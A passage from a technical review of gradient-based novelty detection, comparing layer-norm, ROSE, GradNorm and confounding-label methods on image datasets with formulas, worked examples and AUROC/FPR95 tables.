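More generally, the score vector detects only deviations that a change in some parameter could account for. For example, making all the entries of a model sample positive doesn't change its distance from the mean, so neither contribution changes. If the model had another parameter that shifted all 3,072 entries together, that parameter would contribute about 1,960 for this sample instead of the usual 1.

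Testing two inputs together can also reveal the pattern. Bergamin and colleagues add the two score vectors and measure the length of the sum, which is about 6,100 for two normal samples and 10,100 for two all-positive ones. The second sum is longer because random differences partly cancel when the vectors are added, while the positive shift that both inputs share does not.

### One norm per layer

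The version of Glow that Dauncey and colleagues used has about 44 million parameters, and storing its full Fisher information matrix would take about 7,700 terabytes. They replace each layer's part of the matrix with a multiple of the identity. This leaves the plain gradient norm of each layer and an unknown constant, which a comparison with normal data can remove.

Their detector works in four steps:

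1. Backpropagate the log-likelihood of the input, or the summed log-likelihoods of a batch, and compute the squared gradient norm $f_j$ of each layer $j$.
2. Take the logarithm, $\log f_j$, because the logarithm of a chi-squared variable with many terms is nearly normal.
3. Using normal data held out from training, find the average $m_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of $\log f_j$ for each layer.
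4. Treat the layers as independent and use the negative log of their joint density as the anomaly score.

Apart from terms that are the same for every input, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\frac{\log f_j - m_j}{s_j}\right)^2 ,$$

and a high value means novel. If a layer has $m_j = 2$ and $s_j = 0.5$, a log norm of 3 adds 2 to the score and a log norm of 0.5 adds 4.5. The second input looks more novel because its gradient is unusually small. This protects against the error in the Gaussian example, but it also means that good results do not prove that novel inputs have larger gradients. Dauncey and colleagues do report that the norms are generally larger for novel data, based on histograms of individual layers.

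Rescaling a whole layer shifts $\log f_j$ and $m_j$ by the same amount, so the score doesn't change, but rescaling single weights within a layer still changes it. The identity approximation ignores differences in scale between weights in the same layer, along with all interactions between weights. Dauncey and colleagues defend it with samples from the Fisher information matrix in which diagonal entries are about five times as large as off-diagonal ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each row in a block of 50 weights has 49 off-diagonal entries, which together would be almost ten times as large as the diagonal entry.

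Dauncey and colleagues found that the norms of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, although the correlation fades quickly with distance. An anomaly that affects several neighbouring layers therefore counts more than once.

### Results on single images and small batches

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on five image sets and tested each model on the other four, which gives 20 pairs per type of model. One of the sets, GTSRB, contains photographs of traffic signs. They used the likelihood of the last denoising step for the diffusion model because computing the bound for all 1,000 steps takes about a minute per image. The table lists selected AUROCs for single images.

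| Model | Training data | Novel data | Typicality | Layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CelebA | SVHN | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Glow | GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.892 | 0.801 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| Diffusion | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.901 | 0.557 |

With Glow, the layer norms beat the typicality test on 17 of the 20 pairs and averaged 0.852 against 0.726. With diffusion models, they did better on only 10 pairs and averaged 0.726 against 0.704. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers than the diffusion models (1,353 against 276).

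The weakest results come from models trained on varied photographs. An AUROC of 0.300 means that the gradient norms of faces are usually closer to the ImageNet32 average than those of new ImageNet32 images. This is probably because varied training data produce a wide range of norms, and the norms of a fairly uniform set of faces fall within it. Dauncey and colleagues also question whether such a model should reject other natural photographs, since there is no clear semantic boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32.

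Batches of five images from the same source are much easier to detect. For the model trained on ImageNet32, the AUROC on faces rises from 0.300 for single images to 0.851 for batches, while the typicality test reaches only 0.429. The average over all Glow pairs rises to 0.969. For the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.557 to 0.846, but the typicality test reaches 0.998. The batch figures apply only when an engineer knows that several inputs belong together, such as consecutive frames from one camera.

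The method of combining layers can also decide a result. When Dauncey and colleagues instead converted each layer's norm to a p-value and combined the p-values, the Glow average for single images fell from 0.852 to 0.790. Scores for most dataset pairs changed little, but the score for ImageNet32 against traffic signs fell from 0.997 to 0.448, so the 0.997 may depend on details of the density estimate.

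The method barely worked on a VAE. Its single-image AUROCs ranged from 0.433 to 0.669 and averaged 0.54, against 0.50 for the typicality test. Dauncey and colleagues attribute this to the model, whose samples had plausible colours but little coherent content. That explanation is doubtful, because Glow models stopped early in training also produce worse images, yet Montazeran and Köthe found that they mostly detect novel inputs as well as fully trained models do.

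Montazeran and Köthe used the same anomaly score as Dauncey and colleagues but got some very different results. With a fully trained Glow model, they report 0.9998 for ImageNet32 against CelebA and 0.9996 for ImageNet32 against CIFAR-10, where Dauncey and colleagues reported 0.300 and 0.438. Montazeran and Köthe fitted the normal ranges on the same test split from which they drew the normal images for scoring. This could inflate their results, but they fitted only two numbers per layer, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

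Image processing is a more likely cause. ImageNet32 and CIFAR-10 both contain small photographs of everyday things, so the near-perfect separation suggests the detector reacted to something like sharpness or the method of resizing. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that the detector works mainly on textures and other low-level features.

### Finer approximations of the Fisher information matrix

Choi and colleagues keep more of the matrix, using a technique called EKFAC. For a fully connected layer, they record how the two factors of the gradient, the incoming activations and the backpropagated error, vary over the training data. They use this to find directions in the layer's weight space along which gradients vary roughly independently, then divide the squared gradient along each direction by its training average. This corrects for activations and errors that are always large, which a plain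 norm cannot do.

The anomaly score, ROSE, standardises each layer's statistic and takes the largest excess over the average for normal inputs. Values below the average count as zero, so ROSE tests more directly than the joint density whether novel inputs produce larger gradients. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE's AUROC was 0.907 on SVHN, 0.778 on faces and 0.526 on LSUN scenes. Likelihood regret scored 0.953, 0.682 and 0.513 on the same tests. It processed about 2.5 images per second, while ROSE processed about 110.

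ROSE and likelihood regret may give similar results on VAEs because both respond to how badly the encoder's code distribution fits the image. Choi and colleagues compute ROSE on the encoder's convolutional layers, and likelihood regret retrains the encoder. ROSE estimates from one gradient what likelihood regret measures after 100 training steps. That may also be why ROSE worked on a VAE when the layer norms of Dauncey and colleagues did not, though the two groups trained different networks.

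ROSE still partly detects unusual brightness. When Choi and colleagues multiplied the brightness of the face images by factors between 0.2 and 1.8, the AUROC was 0.954 for the darkest version and 0.976 for the brightest, but only 0.774 at a factor of 0.8. But ROSE was steadier than two detectors that rely on artificially blurred or noisy images, whose AUROCs on the same faces ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.8 in six of the eight versions tested.

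Bergamin and colleagues used a simpler approximation. They kept only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, estimated it from training data and computed one statistic for the whole model. They tested five models per dataset: two versions of Glow, two of PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, and a VAE with several levels of latent variables. The correction did not reliably help. With Fashion-MNIST as normal and MNIST as novel, the corrected statistic did better than the plain gradient norm for four of the five models. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the plain norm did better for all five, by 0.02 to 0.16.

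The plain norm failed badly for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, so this isn't a general argument for it. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation gets worse as models grow. Dauncey and colleagues point to another possible cause, a constant of $10^{-8}$ that the method adds to each diagonal entry to avoid dividing by zero. In layers whose entries are much smaller than this constant, it largely cancels the correction.

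The next table compares the methods on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on single images from SVHN. Where two values appear, they come from two ways of training the model.

| Method | Replacement for the Fisher matrix | Combination of layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain norm, Bergamin and colleagues | Identity | Sum | 0.859, 0.784 |
| Score statistic, Bergamin and colleagues | Diagonal | Sum | 0.794, 0.766 |
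| ROSE, Choi and colleagues | Diagonal | Largest excess over selected layers | 0.940 |
| Layer norms, Dauncey and colleagues | One constant per layer | Joint density | 0.875 |
| Layer norms, Montazeran and Köthe | One constant per layer | Joint density | 0.819 |

Choi and colleagues also used the diagonal for Glow, to save time, and still got a much higher AUROC than Bergamin and colleagues. How a method treats layers may therefore matter more than how good its approximation is. A sum over the whole model lets a few layers dominate, as the total did in the Gaussian example.

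However, the best choice of layers can vary with the data. Choi and colleagues used only one type of layer in Glow, which did better than the full set of convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 but worse with Fashion-MNIST as normal and MNIST as novel (0.562 versus 0.733). An engineer without examples of the novelty would not know which layers to use.

Bergamin and colleagues therefore combine their statistic with the typicality test by converting both to p-values and adding the logarithms. The combination beat each test alone in three of the five models for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It was more useful for guarding against the failure of one test, since it did well on Fashion-MNIST for models where the typicality test alone was at chance.

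### Learnable structure and noise

Dauncey's blog post, *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*, proposes that an input is novel if it contains structure that the model hasn't learned but could learn. This definition would explain why gradients should work as a novelty signal. A driver can learn a lot from seeing a skateboarder for the first time, but nothing from the exact outline of a new cloud, even though that outline is very improbable. Dauncey expects a small gradient both for structure the model has already learned and for detail it cannot learn.

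That expectation holds for averages but not for single inputs. If score vectors from some source share a common part $m$, and their random parts have an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, the summed score vector of $B$ inputs has an expected squared length of

$$B^2\|m\|^2 + B\sigma^2 .$$

For data that the model has fully learned, $m$ is zero. In a batch of five, the common part is multiplied by 25 and the noise by only five, which is consistent with the large gains from batches. With one input, none of the noise cancels. Every sample in the Gaussian example is pure noise of a kind that the model has learned perfectly, yet $S_{\text{mean}}$ averages 3,072 and is 0 only for the input with no noise.

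Weights that a network uses at many positions can average out some of the noise within one image. The parameter that shifted all 3,072 entries together did this in the Gaussian example, and convolutional weights can do it for patterns that recur across an image. For detail that occurs only once, a detector has to allow for the usual amount of noise by comparing the norm with its typical range.

Experiments with artificial images give mixed support to the definition. Choi and colleagues detected single images of random noise with AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.000, which seems to contradict the idea that noise isn't novel. But a model trained on photographs or images of clothes has never had to predict such noise. Although it couldn't learn to predict the exact pixels, it could learn to expect that type of noise, for example by predicting a wider spread of pixel values.

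A large gradient still doesn't show that the model can learn much from the input, because the gradient measures how steeply the likelihood rises at first, rather than how far it can rise. When Xiao and colleagues trained a whole VAE on single images, noise images gained less likelihood than almost every CIFAR-10 image.

Images of one constant colour fit the definition better. They tend to have very high likelihoods already, but the model could still predict them much better. ROSE, which counts only statistics above the normal average, detected them with AUROCs between 0.973 and 1.000.

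Detecting new kinds of object is the closest test of the skateboarder example, and the results are poor. CIFAR-100 contains classes of object that CIFAR-10 lacks, in the same photographic style. Bergamin and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58 for the score statistic with Glow and PixelCNN++, barely above chance. The unfamiliar objects presumably contain learnable structure, but it adds little to the gradient compared with ordinary variation in colour and texture between photographs.

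### Diffusion detectors from 2025 and 2026

Two recent detectors for diffusion models use other quantities. *SCOPED* (2025) resembles Rao's statistic in dividing a squared gradient by a curvature, but it differentiates with respect to the image:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)} .$$

Diffusion models learn to estimate this input gradient, so the detector needs no gradient with respect to the weights. For the Gaussian model, $T = q/(dv)$, which is close to 1 for normal samples and 0 at the mean. A detector that flagged only high values would miss the mean, as $S_{\text{mean}}$ did. Input gradients are also not invariant, unlike the score vector, because the volume term depends on the image and so remains in the derivative.

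*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) compares an image with its denoised versions at several noise levels, using many measures of similarity. It keeps the results as a list to distinguish types of novelty, such as a corrupted picture that an engineer should discard and a new class that the model should learn. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, different novel distributions can produce the same distribution of any single score.

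The detector of Dauncey and colleagues also starts with one norm per layer, but it adds up the results and so loses the distinction between layers. Dauncey suggests in a blog post that different layers should respond to different kinds of novelty, which would be a reason to keep the norms separate.

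## Gradient norms in classifiers, where the true label is missing

A classifier's loss requires a correct label, unlike the losses of autoencoders and generative models. A new input has no label, and if it belongs to an unfamiliar class, none of the classifier's labels is correct. Anyone computing a gradient score for a classifier must therefore choose a substitute target, and that choice determines whether novel inputs get large or small gradients.

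A detector could compute one gradient for each possible label, but Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, point out that the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Most methods instead use a single target, either the class that the network predicts or the uniform distribution, which assigns probability $1/C$ to each of the $C$ classes. Familiar inputs produce small gradients with the predicted class, because a confident output already matches it, and large gradients with the uniform distribution, because a confident output is far from uniform.

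### The last-layer gradient for any target

For the last layer, a short calculation covers both targets. Let $h$ be the vector of features entering the layer, $W$ its weights and $b$ its biases. The raw score of class $k$ is $f_k = \sum_i W_{ik} h_i + b_k$, and the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities $p_k$. With a target distribution $t$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k t_k f_k + \ln \sum_j e^{f_j},$$

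where the second form uses the fact that the target's entries add up to 1. The derivative with respect to $f_k$ is $p_k - t_k$. The weight $W_{ik}$ affects only $f_k$, at the rate $h_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ik}} = h_i\,(p_k - t_k), \qquad \|\nabla_W L\|_1 = \|h\|_1 \sum_k |p_k - t_k| .$$

This product has the same form as the one in the linear decoder, with the features in place of the code and $p - t$ in place of the residual. If the target were the network's own probabilities, the gradient would be zero for every input.

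The uniform target gives

$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \|h\|_1 \sum_k \left|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\right| ,$$

where a high score means familiar. With the predicted class as the target, the error for that class is $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability. The errors for the other classes are their probabilities, which also add up to $1 - p_{\max}$. The score is therefore

$$S_{\text{predicted}} = 2\,\|h\|_1\,(1 - p_{\max}) ,$$

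where a high score means novel.

### Four classes

The table applies both formulas to a classifier with four classes.

| Input | L1 norm of $h$ | Probabilities | Uniform target | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Novel, uncertain output | 6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Novel, confident output | 11 | 0.985, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 16.2 | 0.33 |

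Both scores separate the first two inputs, but in opposite directions. Familiar inputs tend to have larger features, perhaps because training favors a high raw score for the correct class, which larger features make easier to reach. When the target is uniform, larger features and a more confident output both raise a familiar input's score. When the target is the predicted class, larger features still raise the score, but confidence lowers it.

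This conflict can give a novel input the same predicted-class score as a familiar one. For example, a familiar input with a feature norm of 12 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores $2 \times 12 \times 0.3 = 7.2$, the same as the uncertain novel input. The uniform target still separates them, with scores of 10.8 for the familiar input and 2.4 for the novel one. Confidence alone also separates them, since their top probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

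The two scores get almost the same information from the outputs. When only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, their output factors always add up to $2(1 - 1/C)$, so either factor determines the other. For the familiar input in the table, they are 1.44 and 0.06, which add up to 1.5. The advantage of the uniform target therefore comes from how its output factor combines with the feature norm. Dividing $1 - p_{\max}$ by the feature norm instead of multiplying would also make the factors agree.

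Neither target helps with the third input, a novel one that the network confidently assigns to a known class. It looks more familiar than the familiar input on both scores. No formula that uses only the feature norm and the probabilities could do much better, because the norm and the probabilities both look normal for this input. The features may still point in an unusual direction, which a detector could find by comparing them with the features of the training data.

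### The predicted class as the target

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, computed the gradient using the predicted class as the target. They interpreted a large gradient norm as "re-learning-stress", meaning that the network would have to change a lot to fit the prediction if it were true. They trained ten small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, then tested whether the norm separates correctly classified digits from three kinds of novel image.

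On its own, the gradient's L2 norm had an AUROC of 0.873 on handwritten letters, 0.983 on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and 0.911 on random noise. The top softmax probability, the simplest activation-based score, did slightly better on all three, with 0.876, 0.991 and 0.930. Oberdiek and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the output's entropy and the gradient statistics of every layer. The best version reached 0.893 on letters, against 0.884 for entropy alone, but did no better than entropy on CIFAR-10.

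### GradNorm on ImageNet

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) presents GradNorm, the best-known score with the uniform target. GradNorm backpropagates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, which has the same gradient as the cross-entropy loss above because the two differ only by a constant. The score is the L1 norm of the gradient for the last layer's weights. The detector flags inputs with low scores, whereas in the autoencoder methods a large gradient was supposed to indicate novelty. Low scores can indicate novelty here because the score measures how strongly a training step would push the network's output towards uniform, and for many novel inputs the output is already close to uniform.

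Huang and colleagues tested it on a ResNetv2-101, a deep convolutional network, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The novel images came from classes that ImageNet lacks, in four datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and a set of textures. The table gives FPR95 as a percentage, and lower is better.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
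|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated raw scores. The Mahalanobis score is the distance between an input's features and the nearest class average, corrected for how much the features normally vary. GradNorm beat the energy score on every dataset, by 16.33 percentage points on average, but still accepted more than half of the novel images. The Mahalanobis score did better than GradNorm on textures.

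GradNorm also had the lowest average FPR95 in three other tests. With DenseNet-121, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, it averaged 41.00%, against 51.29% for the energy score. With small networks, it averaged 28.39% when they were trained on CIFAR-10 and 56.10% when they were trained on CIFAR-100, against 37.16% and 70.57% for the next-best methods. In the CIFAR tests, it was weakest on scenes from Places365. With the CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 57.85% of them, while ODIN accepted 45.86%.

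### Layer, target, norm and temperature

Huang and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time on ImageNet. The figures in the next table are averages over the same four novel datasets.

| Version | FPR95 (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm (last layer, L1 norm, temperature 1) | 54.70 | 0.863 |
| First block of layers | 73.52 | 0.764 |
| Fourth block of layers | 65.07 | 0.851 |
| All parameters | 69.35 | 0.811 |
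| L2 norm | 76.83 | 0.790 |
| Temperature 0.0625 | 70.95 | 0.747 |
| Temperature 2 | 55.19 | 0.861 |
| Temperature 1024 | 70.87 | 0.768 |
| Feature factor alone, $\lVert h\rVert_1$ | 71.00 | 0.747 |
| Output factor alone | 73.18 | 0.817 |

Using all parameters made the score worse, probably because the less useful gradients of the earlier layers obscure the last layer's signal, as can happen in generative models.

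The last two rows show that neither factor explains GradNorm's result by itself. Each is about as good as the energy score or slightly worse, while their product is much better. Both factors are available after the forward pass. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) start from this fact in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* and argue that the gradient is unnecessary.

The choice of target had the largest effect that Huang and colleagues report. On SUN, replacing the uniform target with the predicted class raised FPR95 by 48.35 points, to about 94.8%, almost the same as the 95% of a random score. The predicted-class score is $1 - p_{\max}$ multiplied by twice the feature norm, and $1 - p_{\max}$ alone ranks images exactly as the top softmax probability does. That probability had an FPR95 of 79.98% on SUN with the same network, so multiplying by the feature norm removed most of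 the signal.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works best because it treats all entries of the gradient equally, whereas higher-order norms emphasise the large ones. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) shows that, for this kind of gradient, a norm of any order is the product of a feature factor and an output factor. For example, if a network with a thousand classes divides its probability equally among ten similar dog breeds, the L1 output factor is 1.98, almost the same as the 2.00 for a fully confident output. The L2 output factor is 0.31, compared with 1.00 for a fully confident output.

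With the L1 version, an image therefore still counts as familiar when the network splits the probability between a few classes. The output factor drops substantially only when the probability is spread over hundreds of classes. This may suit ImageNet, which has many similar classes. The L2 version's score drops much more when the probability is split between a few classes, as the top softmax probability does. Their average FPR95 values are almost the same, at 76.83% for the L2 version and 76.96% for the top softmax probability.

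The best norm also depends on the kind of novel data. Lowering the order from 1 to 0.8 improved FPR95 on textures from 61.42% to 33.40% but worsened it on iNaturalist from 50.03% to 66.25%. The 54.70% result comes from the best of many versions on these four datasets, and an engineer with no novel examples couldn't have known that the L1 norm would perform best. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe GradNorm as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that need tuning.

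Temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax. A very low temperature makes nearly every output fully confident, so the output factor becomes constant and the score depends only on the feature norm. The results match this closely, with an FPR95 of 70.95% at a temperature of 0.0625 and 71.00% for the feature norm alone.

A very high temperature $T$ makes every output nearly uniform. The difference $p_k - 1/C$ is then approximately $(f_k - \bar f)/(CT)$, where $\bar f$ is the average raw score, and this changes how the detector ranks images. It now ranks them by the feature norm times the average distance of the raw scores from their mean. Raising the temperature further hardly affects this ranking, and FPR95 stays between 70.56% and 70.87% for temperatures from 64 to 1024. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to the output factor shrinking towards zero, but shrinking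 every image's detection score by the same proportion would not change the ranking.

Larger networks gave worse results. In a separate comparison of networks from the same family, FPR95 rose from 55.84% to 66.20% when the layers were three times as wide. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of familiar and novel images harder to tell apart.

### Conflicting signs

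Accounts of GradNorm don't always make clear whether a high value indicates a familiar image or a novel one. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) correctly state that familiar images have the larger norm. Jaziri and colleagues list GradNorm among cues that "correlate with being off-manifold", which a reader could easily take to mean that a high value indicates novelty. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) describes it as using gradients of the log-likelihood and doesn't mention the uniform target, which determines the sign. Reversing the sign would lower GradNorm's AUROC on ImageNet from 0.863 to 0.137.

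Some other methods treat a large gradient as a sign of novelty, although their target also favours no class. Lee and AlRegib use a label that marks every class as correct, with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This loss pushes every raw score up, whereas the uniform target pushes high scores down and low scores up, so the gradients differ. Lee and AlRegib argue that a novel image requires a larger update because the network must connect features with a strange label, as it must for a familiar image, but must also learn new features.

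In a first experiment, they trained a network on MNIST digits and found much smaller gradients for new digits than for colour photographs and house numbers. This agrees with their argument, but digit images are mostly black, so the difference may partly reflect brightness.

Their detector computes one squared L2 norm for each set of parameters and passes these norms to a small classifier trained on both familiar and novel images, so it doesn't rely on the sign. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN as novel, it reached an AUROC of 0.998, but the novel images used in training also came from SVHN. Huang and colleagues trained a version on ImageNet with random noise as the only novel examples, and its average FPR95 was 70.15%.

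Maag and Riedlinger look for unfamiliar objects in street scenes by computing a gradient norm for every pixel. They try both the predicted class and the uniform target, and treat a high norm as a sign of novelty in both cases. For the uniform target, this contradicts GradNorm, seemingly because of an error in Maag and Riedlinger's derivation. Their formula has $p_k (C-1)/C$ instead of $p_k - 1/C$, so it isn't zero when the output is uniform.

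The method computes its scores from that formula instead of running backpropagation, so the error affects the results. The version submitted to a public benchmark uses a norm of order 0.5. For the first two outputs in the four-class example, ignoring the features, the formula gives 1.2 for the familiar input and 2.8 for the novel one, while the correct gradient gives 5.4 and 1.5.

The score can still be useful, because a norm of this order is larger when the probability is spread over more classes. On small obstacles left on roads, its area under the precision-recall curve was 69.3%, compared with 52.0% for entropy and 30.1% for the top softmax probability. On a second obstacle dataset it reached 16.5%, below the 20.6% for entropy. These results are evidence for combining output uncertainty with the feature norm, but they are not evidence about the gradient towards a uniform target.

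Whether unknown inputs have larger or smaller gradients than known ones can also depend on the choice of weights. In *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation*, Chen (2025) applied GradNorm's loss to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. CLIP has no final classification layer, so Chen took the gradient with respect to learned parts of the descriptions. Unknown objects had larger gradients than known ones.

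Chen attributes this to the extra matrix that links those parameters to the output. An uncertain output has several sizeable probabilities, so more columns of the matrix contribute to the gradient. That doesn't guarantee a larger norm, since each contribution is smaller and some can cancel. The experiments cover only Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects, but they show that GradNorm's direction is not a general property of its loss. An engineer who uses different weights has to check the direction again on novel examples.

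## Whether gradients tell more than activations

A classifier's last-layer gradient scores depend only on its features and probabilities, which the forward pass already provides. A gradient from an earlier layer also depends on how the error propagates back through the network, so it could contain information that the usual activation-based scores miss. Lee and AlRegib argue that it does, because an unfamiliar input should require changes in many layers. Igoe and colleagues argue that gradient detectors work for a simpler reason and don't need the backward pass. They are right about last-layer scores, but their experiments don't establish this for detectors that use gradients from many layers separately.

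### The argument from missing features

Lee and AlRegib argue that an unfamiliar image requires the network to learn new features as well as a link to the strange label. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a deep network extracts features, and those features should already work well on familiar inputs, so a large change to them suggests that the input is novel.

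*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with digits. A network trained on the digits 0 and 6 learns features for curves and three-way junctions, but none for straight lines. Given a 1, it can only approximate the stroke with curves. A network also trained on the digit 7 has a feature for straight lines, so it should need less change to represent a 1.

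There is also a proposed derivation of the hypothesis that novel inputs produce larger gradients. It treats features as perpendicular directions and relies on the claim that the gradients of known features point towards the missing ones. But the gradient of a fully connected layer is the product of the backpropagated error and the incoming activations, so its entries are multiples of features that the network already computes. The algebra doesn't make that product larger for novel inputs, so the hypothesis depends on experiments.

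### The label with every class marked correct

Both papers call their substitute target a "confounding label", and they usually mark every class as correct. With $\sigma(f_k) = 1/(1+e^{-f_k})$ as the yes-or-no probability for the raw score $f_k$, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \ln \sigma(f_k).$$

The method keeps a list of squared gradient norms, one for each set of weights or biases, instead of adding them up.

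In the last layer, this gradient is again a product of features and output errors, and it can be larger for familiar images, contrary to the hypothesis. The error for class $k$ is $1-\sigma(f_k)$, divided by the number of classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image a raw score of 9 for one class and −1 for the other nine, and gives a novel image a score of 0 for every class. Before the division by ten, the output errors have an L2 length of 2.19 for the familiar image and 1.58 for the novel one. If their features are equally long, the familiar image has the larger gradient. Both sets of scores average zero, and softmax training with weight decay tends to keep the average there. For such images, any larger gradient for the novel image would have to come from earlier layers.

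### Gradients, activations and losses on the same images

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the 2023 paper. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST digits, then tested it on images from MNIST and from five sets of colour images. They recorded the loss and the squared norms of the gradients and activations in several convolutional layers. The gradients were clearly smaller for the digits than for the other images, while the activation norms and losses for the two groups overlapped.

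The overlap in activation norms makes it less likely that the gap in gradients is due simply to image brightness. If brighter pixels had led to larger gradients by increasing the activations, the activation norms should have separated too. The difference probably comes mainly from the backpropagated error, as it should if the hypothesis is correct.

However, each plotted point is the average for one class, so the plots don't show how much individual images overlap. The norm of a layer's activations is also a weak statistic, because it ignores which features are active. A detector that uses the pattern of activations might have separated the datasets as well as the gradients did.

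Lee and colleagues then compared networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gap in gradients between familiar and novel images shrank as the training data became more varied, and was smallest for ImageNet. They attribute this to richer features, which leave less to learn. But the ImageNet network classified only 32% of its test images correctly, so its familiar images may also have produced large gradients, narrowing the gap.

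### A detector trained on labelled novelty

Both papers train their detectors on gradients labelled as coming from familiar or novel images. Lee and AlRegib used 40% of the collected gradients for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each detector learned from four fifths of the dataset it had to recognise as novel. They describe the method as free of hyperparameter tuning, but few engineers will have thousands of labelled examples of the novelty they want to detect.

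The table shows AUROCs from the 2023 paper for a ResNet-18. The top softmax probability and the energy score don't use any novel examples.

| Training data | Novel data | Top softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.813 | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
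| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 0.915 | 0.850 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, fixed | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.895 | 0.858 |

Across two network designs, the gradient detector had the best AUROC in 17 of 24 tests. It was best in 11 of the 12 tests with SVHN as the training data, but in only 6 of the 12 with CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-100 result is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. The network should need new features for the unfamiliar objects, yet the gradient detector did worse than the top softmax probability, even though the detector had trained on labelled CIFAR-100 images. With the other network, a DenseNet, the detector scored 0.821 and the top softmax probability 0.879.

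Some of its success on other datasets may come from image processing. The AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.890 on the "fixed" version of ImageNet, which is meant to remove traces of resizing, and from 0.999 to 0.922 on the fixed version of LSUN scenes.

The unfamiliar label also matters less than the argument suggests. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary label that marks only the predicted class as correct, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.998 on SVHN and from 0.969 to 0.951 on resized ImageNet.

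Results on corrupted images vary just as widely. Lee and AlRegib trained detectors to tell clean images from corrupted ones. At the mildest level of noise, the gradient detector scored 0.9995 on CIFAR-10 images but 0.502, about chance, on traffic signs. A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.255 on traffic signs.

The version that Huang and colleagues trained on random noise comes closest to testing the case where no suitable novel examples are available. Its average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.783, slightly below the 0.793 of the top softmax probability and well below GradNorm's 0.863. But it beat GradNorm on textures, with an FPR95 of 43.39% compared to 61.42%, perhaps because textures resemble noise more than photographs of objects do.

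### The case against the backward pass

To find out whether GradNorm's uniform target is essential, Igoe and colleagues built another score, ExGrad. It averages the gradient norm over all labels, weighting each label by the network's own probability for it. With label $k$, the last-layer gradient has an L1 norm of $2\|h\|_1(1-p_k)$, so the average is

$$S_{\text{ExGrad}} = 2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

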